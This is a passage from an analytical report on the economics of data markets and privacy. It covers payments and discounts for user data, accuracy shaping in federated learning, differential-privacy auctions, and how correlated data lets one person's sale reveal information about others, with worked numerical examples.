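| Unit price, B | Share of privacy cost covered | Total records left | Average payoff before payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| 0.0005 | 50% | 2,000 | 7.60 |
| 0.0009 | 90% | 10,000 | 9.20 |
| 0.00099 | 99% | 100,000 | 11.41 |
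| 0.000999 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 12.82 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 6,000,000 | 9.61 |

A firm that compensates users for half of their privacy loss gets only twice as much data as one that pays nothing. If it compensates them for the whole loss, they sell all their data, which is six times as much as they should. The last two prices in the table differ by 0.1 per cent, and no firm knows its users' privacy losses that precisely.

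This extreme sensitivity comes from the assumption that each record causes a user the same loss of privacy. A firm could avoid it by buying a fixed number of records from each user. If it offered each user 1 for exactly 1,000 records, she would accept, because the payment makes up for her lost privacy and she also gets a slightly better model. A small overpayment would then cost the firm money without bringing in millions of unwanted records.

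The best policy costs 999 in total, about 1 per user, and raises each user's payoff by 5.91 before payments. Users could finance it through a flat subscription and still be far better off. But the firm has to be able to refuse service to people who don't subscribe, or they will free-ride on the fee as they did on the data. The calculation assumes that a user who sells data harms nobody else. If the sale does harm others, the best total amount of data is smaller, and a market can end up with too much data instead of too little.

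### Accuracy as a reward

A service can also reward people who contribute data by giving them a better model than it gives to those who don't. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) studies this idea for groups whose members collect data at a constant cost per record, which can include a privacy risk.

Karimireddy and colleagues' main example is a law that requires makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. Each company would gain access to a larger pool of data. But recording drives is expensive, and a company that receives everyone else's data has less reason to record its own, so the law could shrink the pool. They show that if every member gets the full benefit of the shared data unconditionally, almost none contribute. They add that merely believing others are free-riding makes people less willing to contribute,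 even when nobody is.

The proposed remedy is *accuracy shaping*, which involves no payments. The server pools the data, then gives each member a model whose accuracy depends on what that member contributed. The server can make a model less accurate by training it on only part of the data or by adding noise. A member's model can be no better than the pooled data allows, and should be no worse than one the member could train alone.

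A numerical example shows how much data such a rule can attract. It uses a simplified accuracy curve from Karimireddy and colleagues, on which the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. There are 100 identical members, the highest possible accuracy is 90 per cent, and the difficulty in the formula is 10. Each record a member contributes lowers that member's payoff by 0.000001, on a scale where perfect accuracy is worth 1.

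| Arrangement | Records per member | Accuracy | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member trains alone | 21,500 | 85.7% | 0.835 |
| Everyone gets the pooled model | 215 | 85.7% | 0.857 |
| Best for the members together | 4,640 | 89.1% | 0.886 |
| Most data that accuracy shaping can attract | 62,100 | 89.7% | 0.835 |

The server reaches the last row by rewarding each extra record with accuracy worth slightly more than the record costs, until the member's model is as good as the pooled one. Members then contribute almost 300 times as much as they do when everyone gets the pooled model, but the extra data costs them so much that they are no better off than if they trained alone, and worse off than if they all free-rode. Karimireddy and colleagues set out to maximise data, and argue that this will probably benefit society most in the long run, even if free access is better in the short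 run. A service that aimed to benefit its current members would choose a milder rule that stops near 4,640 records.

The example also shows that the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the accuracy curve. With 100 members, the best total here is about 22 times the free-riding total. With the logarithmic curve in Ding and colleagues' game, it would be 100 times, because the benefits of more data never level off on that curve.

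Accuracy shaping works only if the firm can give different people different versions of the model. It can do this with a film recommender, but Mara's operator can't reserve accurate fault detection for the customers who sold their records, because those customers share masts with everyone else. Accuracy shaping also raises a question of fairness, because people with the most to lose from disclosure would get the worst model, which is hard to defend if the model reads medical scans. And when the server doesn't know members' costs, it has to give up part of the benefit to make it worthwhile for members to report them honestly.

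### Discounts for data

Many firms are more likely to pay for data by charging users less for the service. In *Pay With Your Data*, Mehta, Manchiraju and colleagues model a firm that launches an AI service, trains it on its first customers' data and later sells the improved version in a larger market. Every early customer values the service at 1. A share s of her data is sensitive, and sharing all of it causes her a privacy loss of λ × s, where λ is spread evenly across customers between zero and some maximum. If every early customer shared all her data, the firm's later revenue would rise by v per customer.

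If the firm lets customers control what they share, its most profitable scheme has only two options, even though it could offer more. A customer who shares nothing pays the full price of 1, and one who shares everything gets a discount of v/2. If v is 2, as in the examples that Mehta and colleagues plot, the discount equals the full price, so customers who share everything get the service free. If even the most privacy-sensitive customer would accept a discount smaller than v/2, the firm offers the smallest discount she would accept, and everyone shares.

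Alternatively, the firm can take data from every customer and have an algorithm remove the sensitive parts before training. All customers pay the same price, and people who don't want to share their data can't use the service. The algorithm misses some sensitive data and deletes some harmless data.

The next table compares the two schemes for v = 2, a later market four times the size of the first, and an algorithm that makes each kind of mistake 10 per cent of the time. These values come from Mehta and colleagues, but the sensitive share of 20 per cent is assumed for this example. Data and revenue are averages per early customer, and revenue includes later sales.

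| Highest λ among customers | Data, customer control | Data, redaction | Revenue, customer control | Revenue, redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 6.60 | 6.44 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 5.25 | 6.08 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 5.05 | 4.77 |

When customers worry little about privacy, they share everything for a modest discount, so redaction only discards useful data. At moderate levels of concern, redaction is more profitable because it reduces most people's privacy loss enough to keep them as customers. When concern is very high, redaction still collects about nine times as much data as customer control, but 38 per cent of potential customers refuse the service. Those people would have paid full price and shared nothing under customer control. Numerical comparisons by Mehta and colleagues show the same pattern, with redaction earning more in a broad middle range and customer control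 earning more at both ends.

If customers can separate their sensitive data from the rest, control becomes more attractive. The firm can then offer a third option, a smaller discount for sharing only harmless data, and customers do much of the algorithm's work themselves. In the main model, customers cannot separate the data because the sensitive parts are scattered across many files.

Redaction also raises a problem of trust. Deleting harmless data by mistake always lowers the firm's revenue, but failing to delete sensitive data can raise it. If even the most sensitive customer has a λ below v, the firm earns more when it leaves more sensitive data in. Customers in the model know the error rates and pay less when more of their data leaks. Real customers can't check those rates, so a firm could promise careful redaction and profit from doing it badly.

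### Why a firm that pays still buys too little

Early customers in this model don't benefit from the improved service, so they can't free-ride on its accuracy. The firm collects the whole value of the improvement when it sells the later version, but it still buys too little data. When customers control their data, society would do best if everyone with a λ up to v/s shared, but the firm's discount attracts only those with a λ up to half that level. With the figures in the middle row of the table, a quarter of customers share when half should.

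Users supply too little data because the firm offers everyone the same discount. To win one more customer, it also has to raise the discount for everyone who would have shared anyway. Mehta and colleagues show that this exactly doubles the cost of the last customer's data when λ is evenly spread. The shortfall disappears only if the firm wants to attract everybody.

Free-riding returns once customers can wait. In an extension with two early periods, some customers are less sensitive about privacy than others. In one equilibrium, the less sensitive customers buy at once and share everything. The others wait, buy the version improved by that data, and share nothing. This happens when the customers who wait gain more from the improvement than they lose by waiting.

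Chen (2025), in *Paying Consumers for Their Data*, reaches a similar result for a firm that also earns money from data directly, for instance through targeted advertising. The firm sells a digital product and offers a discount to users who let it collect their data. Sharing data also makes the product more useful to them through personalisation. The discount and the extra usefulness together compensate users for sharing, and their combined value equals the privacy loss of the last user willing to share. Users with smaller privacy losses gain the difference.

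Suppose the basic product is worth 10 to everyone, sharing raises its value to 12, and each sharer's data earns the firm 6. Sharing then creates a gain of 8 before privacy loss. If λ is evenly spread, sharers receive half of this, or 4. The firm charges them 8 for a product worth 12, while everyone else pays 10. If the data earned the firm 30 instead, compensation would be 16 and the price would fall to −4, so sharers would get the product free plus 4 in cash. Chen describes this as income from data *cross-subsidising* the product. Users may therefore be compensated for their data even when the price is zero, though they might receive less than they would if the firm also paid cash. Chen notes that firms may avoid cash because people could open several accounts to collect it.

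In either model, a firm attracts people whose privacy losses are at most half the cutoff that would be best, given the quality of its product. This shortfall is far smaller than in the unpaid game, where 1,000 users supplied only a thousandth of the best total. The firm does better because it can charge for much of what data is worth, while each unpaid user considers only her own small share of that value.

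Regulation can weaken the firm's ability to charge. In November 2023, Meta introduced a choice between paying a subscription and consenting to personalised advertising, and the European Commission objected in July 2024. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms have to offer people who refuse consent an equivalent service that uses less of their data. This requirement could also limit accuracy shaping on those platforms. Chen argues that if the alternative has to be free, people who refuse consent free-ride on the product. The firm then invests less in quality and fewer people share data, although consumers as a group can still gain because everyone gets the basic product free.

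In the extreme case, where sharing data doesn't improve the product for the user, the firm in Chen's model stops investing in the product altogether. That conclusion depends on the firm earning nothing from people who refuse to share. Chen cites a study by Johnson and colleagues in which a platform's revenue from such users fell by 52 per cent. A firm that kept almost half its revenue from these users would still have a reason to maintain a good product.

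The firm may also have its own reasons to stop collecting data. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* (Gurkan and de Véricourt, 2022) studies a company that hires an outside provider to build its model. In the *flywheel*, customers generate data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more customers. The company cannot be sure how hard the provider works on the algorithm, and more data changes the provider's incentive to work. If effort improves accuracy more when data is plentiful, the company charges less for its product than it otherwise would, and if effort improves accuracy less, it charges more.

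Collecting more data per user raises the company's profit only up to a point, after which profit may fall. For example, a provider with abundant data might work less carefully and rely on the data to compensate. The company would then turn down free records, even if its customers were willing to supply them and wanted a more accurate product.

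## Buying accuracy when privacy loss is measured and paid for

In most of the models so far, a user's privacy loss depends on how many records she hands over. A buyer that wants only a statistic can instead use everybody's records, add noise to the result and pay each person for a loss of λ × ε, where ε limits how much her records can affect the result. The buyer then chooses and pays for an amount of ε, much as it would for a number of records.

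### How much privacy an accurate count needs

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 10,000 patients, and an analyst wants to know how many have a certain condition. In the auction that Ghosh and Roth designed for this case, patients can't lie about their diagnosis, because the hospital already knows it. They can lie about λ to get a higher payment. (Uncredited figures are again fresh calculations.)

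The analyst has to buy a little privacy from almost everyone. For a count that falls within 100 of the truth at least two-thirds of the time, Ghosh and Roth's main theorem requires an ε of at least 0.0025 from at least 9,600 of the 10,000 patients. Suppose that more than 400 patients had a smaller ε. At least 200 of them would share the same diagnosis. Switching those 200 diagnoses would change the true count by 200, but the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. The algorithm would still give roughly its old answer at least 40 per cent of the time, and that answer would now be wrong by more than 100, so it would miss the target more often than the one-third of the time allowed. Drawing a random sample doesn't avoid the requirement, because every patient who might be sampled has some influence on the result.

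The auction buys data from the 9,900 patients who state the lowest λ. It assumes that half of the remaining 100 have the condition, so the count is off by at most 50. It then adds *Laplace noise*, which is symmetric around zero and whose average size, or scale, the analyst sets to 100. One patient's diagnosis changes the count by 1, so ε is 1/100. The noise is within 110 of zero two-thirds of the time, and the total error is then at most 160.

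Every seller receives the amount that would just compensate the first patient the auction leaves out. If that patient has a λ of €500, each seller gets €5. A seller with a λ of €100 loses privacy worth €1 to her, so her net gain is €4. She can't raise her payment by exaggerating her λ, because the payment depends on someone else's, and if she exaggerates too much she loses the sale. A patient with a λ of €600 could understate it to get in, but she would receive at most €5 for a loss of €6.

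The total here is €49,500, and the patients near the top of the ranking determine it. If the 9,901st patient had a λ of €50,000, the analyst would owe every seller €500.

Ghosh and Roth also design a version for an analyst with a fixed budget. It adds sellers until an equal share of the budget would no longer compensate the next one for their privacy loss. Each added seller increases the others' privacy loss, because the count carries less noise when it leaves fewer people out. Going from 9,800 sellers to 9,900 doubles everyone's ε from 0.005 to 0.01.

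Both versions give all sellers the same ε, even if some would accept a larger one. *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* argues that this over-protects those sellers and reduces accuracy, and that ε should be set separately for each person.

### When the asking price gives away the diagnosis

A patient's asking price can be a clue to her diagnosis. The auction above compensates her for the use of her diagnosis but not for what her stated λ reveals about it. Ghosh and Roth prove that if λ has no upper limit and the analyst must protect it too, no auction of this kind can produce a useful count while covering everyone's losses.

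The proof uses the fact that the analyst sees the total payment. Any count better than a guess needs values of ε that add up to at least 0.288. If every patient had a λ of €1 million, the analyst would have to pay at least €288,000, and a smaller total would be impossible. Under differential privacy, a result that is impossible for one set of patients must be impossible for every set, because otherwise it would reveal which set it came from. The analyst could therefore never pay less than €288,000, even to patients who barely cared about privacy. The same argument works for any larger λ, so no finite payment is enough.

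This argument would fail if outsiders couldn't see the payments, or if differential privacy were defined slightly more loosely, to allow a tiny chance of a larger leak. In *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014) give an argument that works in both cases. They start with a database in which nobody has the condition and nobody cares about privacy, so payments are modest. Then they give one patient the condition and an enormous λ. Her payment can't rise much, because patients who don't care about privacy would then claim an enormous λ too. Since a modest payment has to cover her loss, the published count can hardly depend on her. Next they set her λ back to zero, which again hardly changes the count, and repeat the process with the next patient. Once every patient has the condition, the published count is still about the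 same as at the start.

The result depends on the assumption that privacy losses have no upper limit. Nissim and colleagues point out that if nobody could lose more than some amount L, the analyst could pay everyone L and publish the exact count. This would solve the problem in principle, but everyone would have to be paid for the largest possible loss. Ghosh and Roth object to a milder remedy, capping the λ that the auction accepts, because people above the cap would stay out and the count would be biased in a way that nobody could measure.

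### Three ways around the impossibility

Fleischer and Lyu assume that everyone knows how λ is distributed among people with each kind of data. In their example of a register of damaged cars, suppose λ is spread evenly from 0 to €1,000 among owners of damaged cars and from 0 to €200 among owners of undamaged cars. At ε = 0.1, a flat offer of €16 would attract 80 per cent of the owners of undamaged cars but 16 per cent of the owners of damaged ones, so a refusal would suggest a damaged car. The proposed contract instead pays €80 if the car turns out to be damaged and €16 if it doesn't. Now 80 per cent of each group accepts, so a refusal reveals nothing about the car, and the analyst divides the number of damaged cars among those who accept by 0.8 to estimate the total.

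The contract works only if the assumed distributions are right. If λ actually ranged up to €2,000 among owners of damaged cars, only 40 per cent of them would accept, and the analyst would estimate half the true number.

A payment of exactly €80 would also reveal the damage, so the mechanism adds noise to payments. With these figures, the noise has an average size of €640. An owner with a damaged car would get €80 on average, but 44 per cent of the time she would owe the analyst money. The guarantee that nobody loses by taking part holds only on average.

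*Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) assumes no knowledge of the distribution. In its model, a surveyor stops passers-by at random and offers each a fixed price. If too few people in a group accept, the surveyor raises the price and approaches a new group, and only the last group's answers count. The method also adds noise to the number of people who accept, which limits what anyone can infer from a single refusal. But a person who refuses still loses a little privacy without compensation, and she can't avoid being asked. Ligett and Roth call the first stage the "Harassment Mechanism" and drop the guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

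To estimate a population share to within 0.1, the surveyor starts with 10,000 people and raises the price until about 98.75 per cent accept. A sixth of the participants in *Money Walks* wouldn't sell their location data at any price, so with people like them the surveyor would keep raising the price almost indefinitely.

Nissim and colleagues assume that patients with the condition tend to have a higher λ than those without it, and that patients care about disclosing λ only because it hints at the diagnosis. The analyst sets the payment at an equal share of the budget, which is €5 if there is €50,000 for 10,000 patients. With ε = 0.01, each patient with a λ of up to €250 receives this payment. The analyst pays the others nothing and counts them as healthy whatever their diagnosis, so their records can't influence the result.

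Nobody loses by taking part, but the count can be badly wrong. If 500 patients have the condition and 300 of them have a λ above €250, the published figure averages 200 because it leaves out those 300. Nissim and colleagues also prove that no mechanism of this type, even one that adapts its budget to the patients, can be accurate for every possible set of λs.

### Users who benefit from the estimate

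The analyst in these auctions is the only one who cares about accuracy. Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, give users a stake in it too. A platform wants to estimate an average, such as the typical effect of a treatment, and each user has one measurement that differs from the true average by chance. A user's total cost is

error + λ × ε − payment,

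where the error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The platform minimises the error plus its total payments. It doesn't know anyone's λ, but it knows the distribution, and it assumes that λ is unrelated to the data.

A user who doesn't take part gets no payment and doesn't see the estimate. She has to rely on her own measurement, whose error is VAR, the variance of a single measurement. Assuming that nonparticipants can't see the estimate removes one form of free-riding. This assumption fits a report that only contributors can read, but not a shared service like Mara's mobile network.

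To get honest reports at the lowest cost, the platform pays a user with sensitivity λ

λ × ε(λ) + ∫ ε(z) dz − (VAR − error),

where the integral runs from λ upwards. The first term compensates her for her privacy loss. The integral removes the temptation to exaggerate: a user with a λ of €10 could claim €20 and collect compensation at the higher rate, so the platform has to leave her at least as well off for telling the truth. The last term deducts the benefit she gets from a better estimate.

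Because of that deduction, the platform can pay all n users less when its estimate is more accurate. It therefore gives the error a weight of n + 1, counting it once for itself and once for each user. This means the platform takes everyone's benefit into account, unlike a user in the unpaid withdrawal game.

The platform still buys less privacy than it would if it knew each λ. It treats each user as if her sensitivity were λ + F(λ)/f(λ), where F(λ) is the share of users with a lower λ and f(λ) is the density of users at λ. The second term reflects the payments that get less sensitive users to report λ truthfully. When λ is spread evenly from zero, the sum is 2λ, the same doubling that Mehta and colleagues found for discounts.

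The table shows the best ε for 10,000 users with λ spread evenly between 0 and €1,000. Measurements are spread evenly over a range of 1, and a squared error of 1 would cost the platform and each user €1,000.

| λ | ε | Privacy loss | Payment before the deduction for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.62 | €0 | €11.70 |
| €10 | 0.45 | €4.50 | €10.80 |
| €20 | 0.29 | €5.80 | €8.40 |
| €30 | 0.13 | €3.80 | €4.30 |
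| €38 or more | 0 | €0 | €0 |

ε falls in a straight line as λ rises and reaches zero at about €38. The platform gives more weight to measurements from people with a larger ε, and the least sensitive users earn the most because they sell the most. Only 378 of the 10,000 users sell anything, whereas Ghosh and Roth's analyst had to buy from nearly everyone. The difference comes from the assumption that λ is unrelated to the data, which makes the 378 least sensitive users as representative as any other group. Fallah and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail, for instance with financial data, and that the sample would then be biased.

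Giving some users more privacy than they require can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose 9,900 users accept an ε of at most 0.01, the other 100 accept up to 1, and every measurement is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the platform weights users in proportion to the ε they accept, those 100 users determine about half of the estimate, and chance differences among them cause most of the error. Giving everyone equal weight and an ε of 0.01, a hundredth of what those 100 users would accept, reduces the squared error by two-thirds.

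In the example with the table, the estimate is so much better than a single measurement that access to it is worth €83 to each user. The payment formula then gives every user a negative amount. Users who sell nothing would pay €83 for access, and the most generous sellers would pay €71. The platform would collect about €826,000 in total. Fallah and colleagues define payments as zero or more, so the formula contradicts their definition in cases like this one.

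If everyone can see the estimate, including people who stay out, the platform can no longer deduct the €83. It then pays sellers €2,940 in total instead of collecting €826,000. Fallah and colleagues show that the best values of ε don't change, so in their model free-riding on the estimate costs the platform money but doesn't reduce accuracy, because payment replaces the lost motive to take part.

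### Who adds the noise

So far the seller has trusted the buyer to see her data and add the noise afterwards. In *local* differential privacy, her own device instead adds noise before any data leaves it, so she doesn't need to rely on the buyer's promises. Fallah and colleagues cite Apple as a company that collects data this way.

The cost of this protection is easiest to see for the average of n values that lie within a range of 1. The calculation below, which is this report's own, covers only the users' privacy losses, not the extra payments that induce honest reports, and assumes everyone has the same λ. The noise in the final average has variance v.

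1. With a trusted collector, one person can move the average by at most 1/n. Laplace noise with variance v has a scale of √(v/2), so each person's ε is (1/n) × √(2/v). Multiplying by λ and adding up over n people gives a total bill of λ√(2/v).
2. With noise on the user's side, each person's value can change by 1, so an ε for her requires noise with variance 2/ε². Averaging n such values reduces the variance to 2/(nε²). Setting this equal to v gives ε = √(2/(nv)) and a total bill of λ√(2n/v).

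The trusted collector's bill doesn't depend on the number of people. The bills below are for λ = €50 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| People | Trusted collector, each | Trusted collector, total | User-side noise, each | User-side noise, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €0.71 | €7,071 | €70.71 | €707,107 |
| 1,000,000 | €0.007 | €7,071 | €7.07 | €7,071,068 |

Adding people reduces each person's influence at the same rate as it increases the number to pay, so the total payment for privacy stays the same. Ligett and Roth note the same thing about the cheapest uniform offer in their survey. Because a larger sample also reduces sampling error, a trusted collector that wants an average should recruit as many people as it can. In practice, the cost of sending a million people less than a cent each would probably exceed the payments. Halving the standard deviation of the noise,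 however, doubles the total payment under either arrangement.

User-side noise costs √n times as much because each of the n users needs their own noise to hide them, while the collector needs to add noise only once. Fallah and colleagues prove that in their more general model, where λ varies, the platform never does worse with central noise than with user-side noise.

However, an individual user can get a smaller ε under user-side noise. Suppose all users have the same λ except one, who is slightly more sensitive. A trusted collector that drops her has to give more weight to everyone else, which raises their ε and their payments, so it may prefer to keep her. With user-side noise, the weights don't affect anyone's ε, so the platform can drop her without raising the others' compensation, and she loses no privacy.

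### Selling noisy answers and private models

Data markets often put an intermediary between the people who supply data and the buyers who use it. *Privacy Data Pricing* (Bo and Chang, 2025) models a buyer who requests a weighted sum of people's data and chooses how much noise to accept. The intermediary charges the buyer for the answer and pays each person λ × ε for their privacy loss. If the buyer requests an average, the total compensation is λ√(2/v), as above.

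The price has to prevent *arbitrage*, in which a buyer combines cheap answers to avoid paying for an expensive one. A buyer could purchase two independent answers, each with noise variance 2v, and average them to get a variance of v. An answer with variance v therefore can't cost more than twice as much as one with variance 2v. Bo and Chang use a price that doubles whenever the variance halves, but never falls below the total compensation paid to users.

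Suppose the most accurate answer on offer has a noise standard deviation of 0.01, and the people whose data it uses must be paid €7,071. If that answer is worth less than €7,071 to the buyer, there is no sale. If it is worth more than €14,142, the intermediary makes a profit. Between those values, the buyer purchases an answer but the intermediary only breaks even. The threshold for profit is twice the compensation because, on this price schedule, buyers choose a level of accuracy that costs half of what it is worth to them.

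The break-even range comes from the price schedule, not from privacy. An intermediary that sold one version at one price could profit whenever the answer was worth more than €7,071. Bo and Chang also assume that each person's λ is known, which avoids the problem of getting people to report honestly that the auctions were designed to solve.

*Dealer* (Liu, 2020) applies the idea to trained models. A broker trains several versions of a model with different privacy levels and sells them at different prices. People who supply data can set a fixed limit on their privacy loss, ε, or a flexible one that the broker may exceed for extra compensation. More accurate versions use data from people with looser limits.

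The broker divides the compensation using the *Shapley value* rather than by privacy loss alone. This value averages how much a person's data improves the model over all the groups of other people she could join. A simpler method would measure how much worse the model gets without her data, but it would pay nothing to someone whose data has an exact copy elsewhere in the set. Calculating the exact Shapley value may require training a model on every possible group, which is over a million models for 20 people, so the broker estimates it from random orderings of the people. Payments based on contribution can fail to reflect how much the sale harms a person's privacy. Someone with very private but unhelpful records would earn little and would have to protect herself through the limit she sets.

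### What ε leaves out

Under a trusted collector, ε measures only what others can learn from the published result. A company that stored every one of Mara's movements and published nothing would have an ε of zero. But much of her objection may be to the company having the data at all, since employees could look at it and thieves could steal it. With user-side noise, ε covers what the company receives, so it is closer to the loss she feels. The bills in the table use the same λ for both, so they may exaggerate the advantage of a trusted collector. But for user-side noise to be cheaper with 10,000 people, its λ would have to be over 100 times lower than the trusted collector's.

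Even for published results, ε is a worst case. Nissim and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes a noisy total for everyone except one person, and also publishes a noisy version of her data only if that total is zero. Her ε reflects the rare case in which her data appears. If everyone knows that the total is almost certainly large, her expected loss is close to zero. They argue that λ × ε should be treated as an upper limit on a person's loss, not the loss itself. Ghosh and Roth's auction then no longer guarantees that people will report λ honestly. For example, a patient for whom λ × ε is €6 but whose real loss is €3 would gain by understating λ to win a €5 payment.

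Ligett and Roth found another problem, which arises when a single ε measures the whole privacy loss. Suppose a surveyor offers a passer-by $100 and promises to protect both her decision and her answers with the same ε. If her loss depends on that ε alone, it's the same whether she accepts or refuses, so she should accept any payment above zero. Being asked would also cause her the full loss, even if nobody used her data. They consider this unrealistic and measure the two stages separately, so a person who refuses loses nothing from the use of answers she never gave.

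The size of λ is also uncertain, and none of the auction papers measures it. In Ghosh and Roth's argument, λ is a person's whole expected future well-being. If that were worth €1 million, the trusted collector's bill for an average with noise of 0.01 would rise from €7,071 to €141 million. In *Money Walks*, the median participant wanted €22.50 for six weeks of location data. At that λ, €22.50 would pay for an ε of about 0.00002. People either regard most of their well-being as safe from such disclosures or don't think about the risk in these terms.

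### From one average to a large model

The bill stays constant only for a single average. If a buyer wants d averages from the same people, all with the same noise, the simplest method gives each average its own ε. These add up, so the bill becomes d × λ√(2/v). A thousand averages would cost €7.1 million, compared with €7,071 for one. Under looser definitions of differential privacy, the bill grows at a rate closer to the square root of d, but large models have billions of internal numbers, so the increase would still be large.

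Training also uses the same data many times. Private training methods limit each person's influence on every step and add noise each time, and the privacy losses accumulate. Adding contributors still dilutes each person's influence, so the payment needed per person probably does fall, but the results for averages don't imply that the total payment stays constant.

The payment rule also depends on how ε affects accuracy. The platform can calculate this for an average before it buys anything, but for a language model someone has to train the model privately and measure the result. Fallah and colleagues list estimating several quantities at once as an open problem, and say that their approach would carry over once someone found the best private estimator for the task. Liu's broker needs no formula because it trains the versions first and asks buyers what they would pay for each, but the method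 covers only a standard family of supervised models.

It is also hard to define what counts as one person's data. Each patient in the auction had a single diagnosis, but Mara has 6,000 records, and a writer may have thousands of posts in a language model's training data. If a company promises an ε of 0.01 for each record, the limits add up to an ε of 60 for all of Mara's records. At λ = €50, her loss under the linear formula is €3,000, but a guarantee that allows probabilities to change by a factor of e^60 gives her no meaningful protection.

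## When one person's sale reveals information about others

In the auctions, a patient who sells nothing has an ε of zero and loses no privacy. But if Mara's partner sells his location history, the operator can work out where she sleeps and when she is away, even if she has withheld all her own records. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues argue in *Too Much Data* that these leaks make data too cheap and lead people to share too much of it, whereas free-riding leads them to share too little.

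### Two people with nearly the same data

Their opening example has one platform and two users whose data is almost perfectly correlated, so anyone who knows one user's data can predict the other's. Let the two be Mara and her partner, who travel everywhere together. Full knowledge of either person is worth 1 to the platform. It would cost him 0.5 in privacy and her 5. (Her 5 is invented, and figures without a source are again fresh calculations.)

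If the couple's data were unrelated, the platform would buy only his, for 0.5, and welfare would rise by 0.5. But because their data is nearly identical, his sale exposes her too. She loses privacy worth 5 to her whether or not she sells, so she will sell her own data for almost nothing. Her sale would likewise expose him, so his price also falls to almost nothing. The platform gains 2 and the couple loses 5.5, so welfare falls by 3.5.

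This outcome requires each to expect the other to sell. At a price near zero, they could equally well both refuse, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume that users settle on whichever outcome the platform prefers. Without this assumption, the platform could still get both to sell by paying him 0.5 first and then offering her almost nothing.

### Prices fall as more people sell

In the general model, the platform tries to estimate a quantity for each person, such as how much she would pay for insurance. Each person's data is a noisy measurement of that quantity, with a noise variance of 1. With no data, the platform's average squared error is 1 in the examples here. *Leaked information* is the amount by which data reduces that error. For each unit of leaked information, the platform gains 1 and the person loses λ.

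Let r be the error that remains about Mara after everyone else has sold. Her own data would reduce it by a further r²/(1 + r), so the lowest price she accepts is

price = λ × r² / (1 + r).

If nobody else sells, r is 1 and her price is λ/2. Other people's sales reduce r and therefore her price. The table shows the price and the total privacy loss for each seller in a group where λ is €10 for everyone and every pair of people has the same correlation.

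| People who sell | Price, correlation 0.5 | Privacy loss | Price, correlation 0.9 | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5.00 | €5.00 | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| 2 | €4.08 | €5.33 | €2.22 | €6.27 |
| 10 | €2.40 | €6.15 | €0.36 | €8.28 |
| 100 | €1.75 | €6.60 | €0.11 | €9.00 |

The platform pays each seller only for what her own data adds. In the bottom row, at a correlation of 0.9, each person loses €9.00 of privacy and receives 11 cents. The platform pays less than €4 for ten people's data, but would have paid €5 to a single seller. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same effect with two users once their correlation exceeds about 0.85.

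Unless the correlation is perfect, the price levels off above zero, because part of what the platform wants to know about each person is unrelated to anyone else. At a correlation of 0.5, the price never falls below €1.67.

### When closing the market raises welfare

Information about a person adds to welfare if λ, the value she places on keeping it private, is below 1, the value the platform places on having it. It reduces welfare if her λ is above 1. People with a λ below 1 always sell. The market works well as long as nobody with a λ above 1 has data that resembles anyone else's. If some do, they lose privacy when other people sell, and may then sell their own data because they have little privacy left to protect.

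Privacy-sensitive people can also expose each other. Suppose two users each have a λ of 2, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The platform wouldn't buy from only one, because that would cost it 1 and bring in 0.82. But it can buy from both for 0.55 each and make a small profit, while each user loses 1.19 in privacy.

Closing the market raises welfare if the harm that willing sellers do to privacy-sensitive people exceeds the most the market could gain from information about the sellers themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten people. Members of the first have a λ of 0.9, and correlations within each group are 0.05. If members of the second have a λ of 5, closing the market helps once the correlation between the groups exceeds about 0.055. This threshold is low partly because the willing sellers value their privacy almost as much as the platform values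 their data, so their sales create little value. If the willing sellers' λ were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.12.

### Competition between platforms

A rival platform can't undo what other users have revealed, but users can try to limit what is revealed about them by joining a platform with fewer people like them. An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2019), uses an example with two users to show that this can raise or lower welfare. Suppose their correlation is 0.8 and the first user has a λ of 0.5. If the second has a λ of 3, moving to separate platforms protects her and raises welfare from −0.39 to 0.25. If she also has a λ of 0.5, moving to separate platforms raises the price of each user's data from 0.14 to 0.25, but welfare falls from 0.60 to 0.50 because each platform makes worse predictions.

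Competition can therefore raise prices without making the market work better. It offers little protection if people want to be on the same platform as their friends, or if each platform can infer information about people who joined the other. When the benefits of sharing a platform are very strong, the outcome can be efficient, because a platform that behaves badly might lose all its users at once, but inefficient outcomes remain possible.

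### Taxes and mediated sharing

A government could in principle tax each sale according to the harm it does to others, but it would have to know everyone's λ and all the correlations. A uniform tax can stop the wrong sales. In an example from the 2019 version, three users have λs of 0.1, 0.5 and 8, and the first user's data reveals something about both of the others. Ideally, only the second user would sell. But the platform values the first user's data most, so a rising tax stops the second user from selling before it stops the first.

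Acemoglu and colleagues instead propose a trusted *mediator* that collects everyone's data, including data from people who don't want to sell. The mediator removes from each person's data whatever is correlated with other people's data, and passes on only the sellers' transformed data. The platform learns nothing about those who refuse, so it has to compensate each seller for her whole privacy loss, and total welfare can no longer be negative.

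They also claim that the platform learns as much about each seller as before, and that welfare is never lower than in the ordinary market. Neither claim follows from their formula. If two people have a correlation of 0.9 and only one sells, mediation reduces the information about the seller from 0.5 to 0.018, because most of what predicts the seller also predicts the other person. If the seller's λ is 0 and the other person's is 2, welfare is 0.095 in the ordinary market and 0.018 with the mediator. Mediation protects people who refuse to sell, but it can remove most of the value of other people's data.

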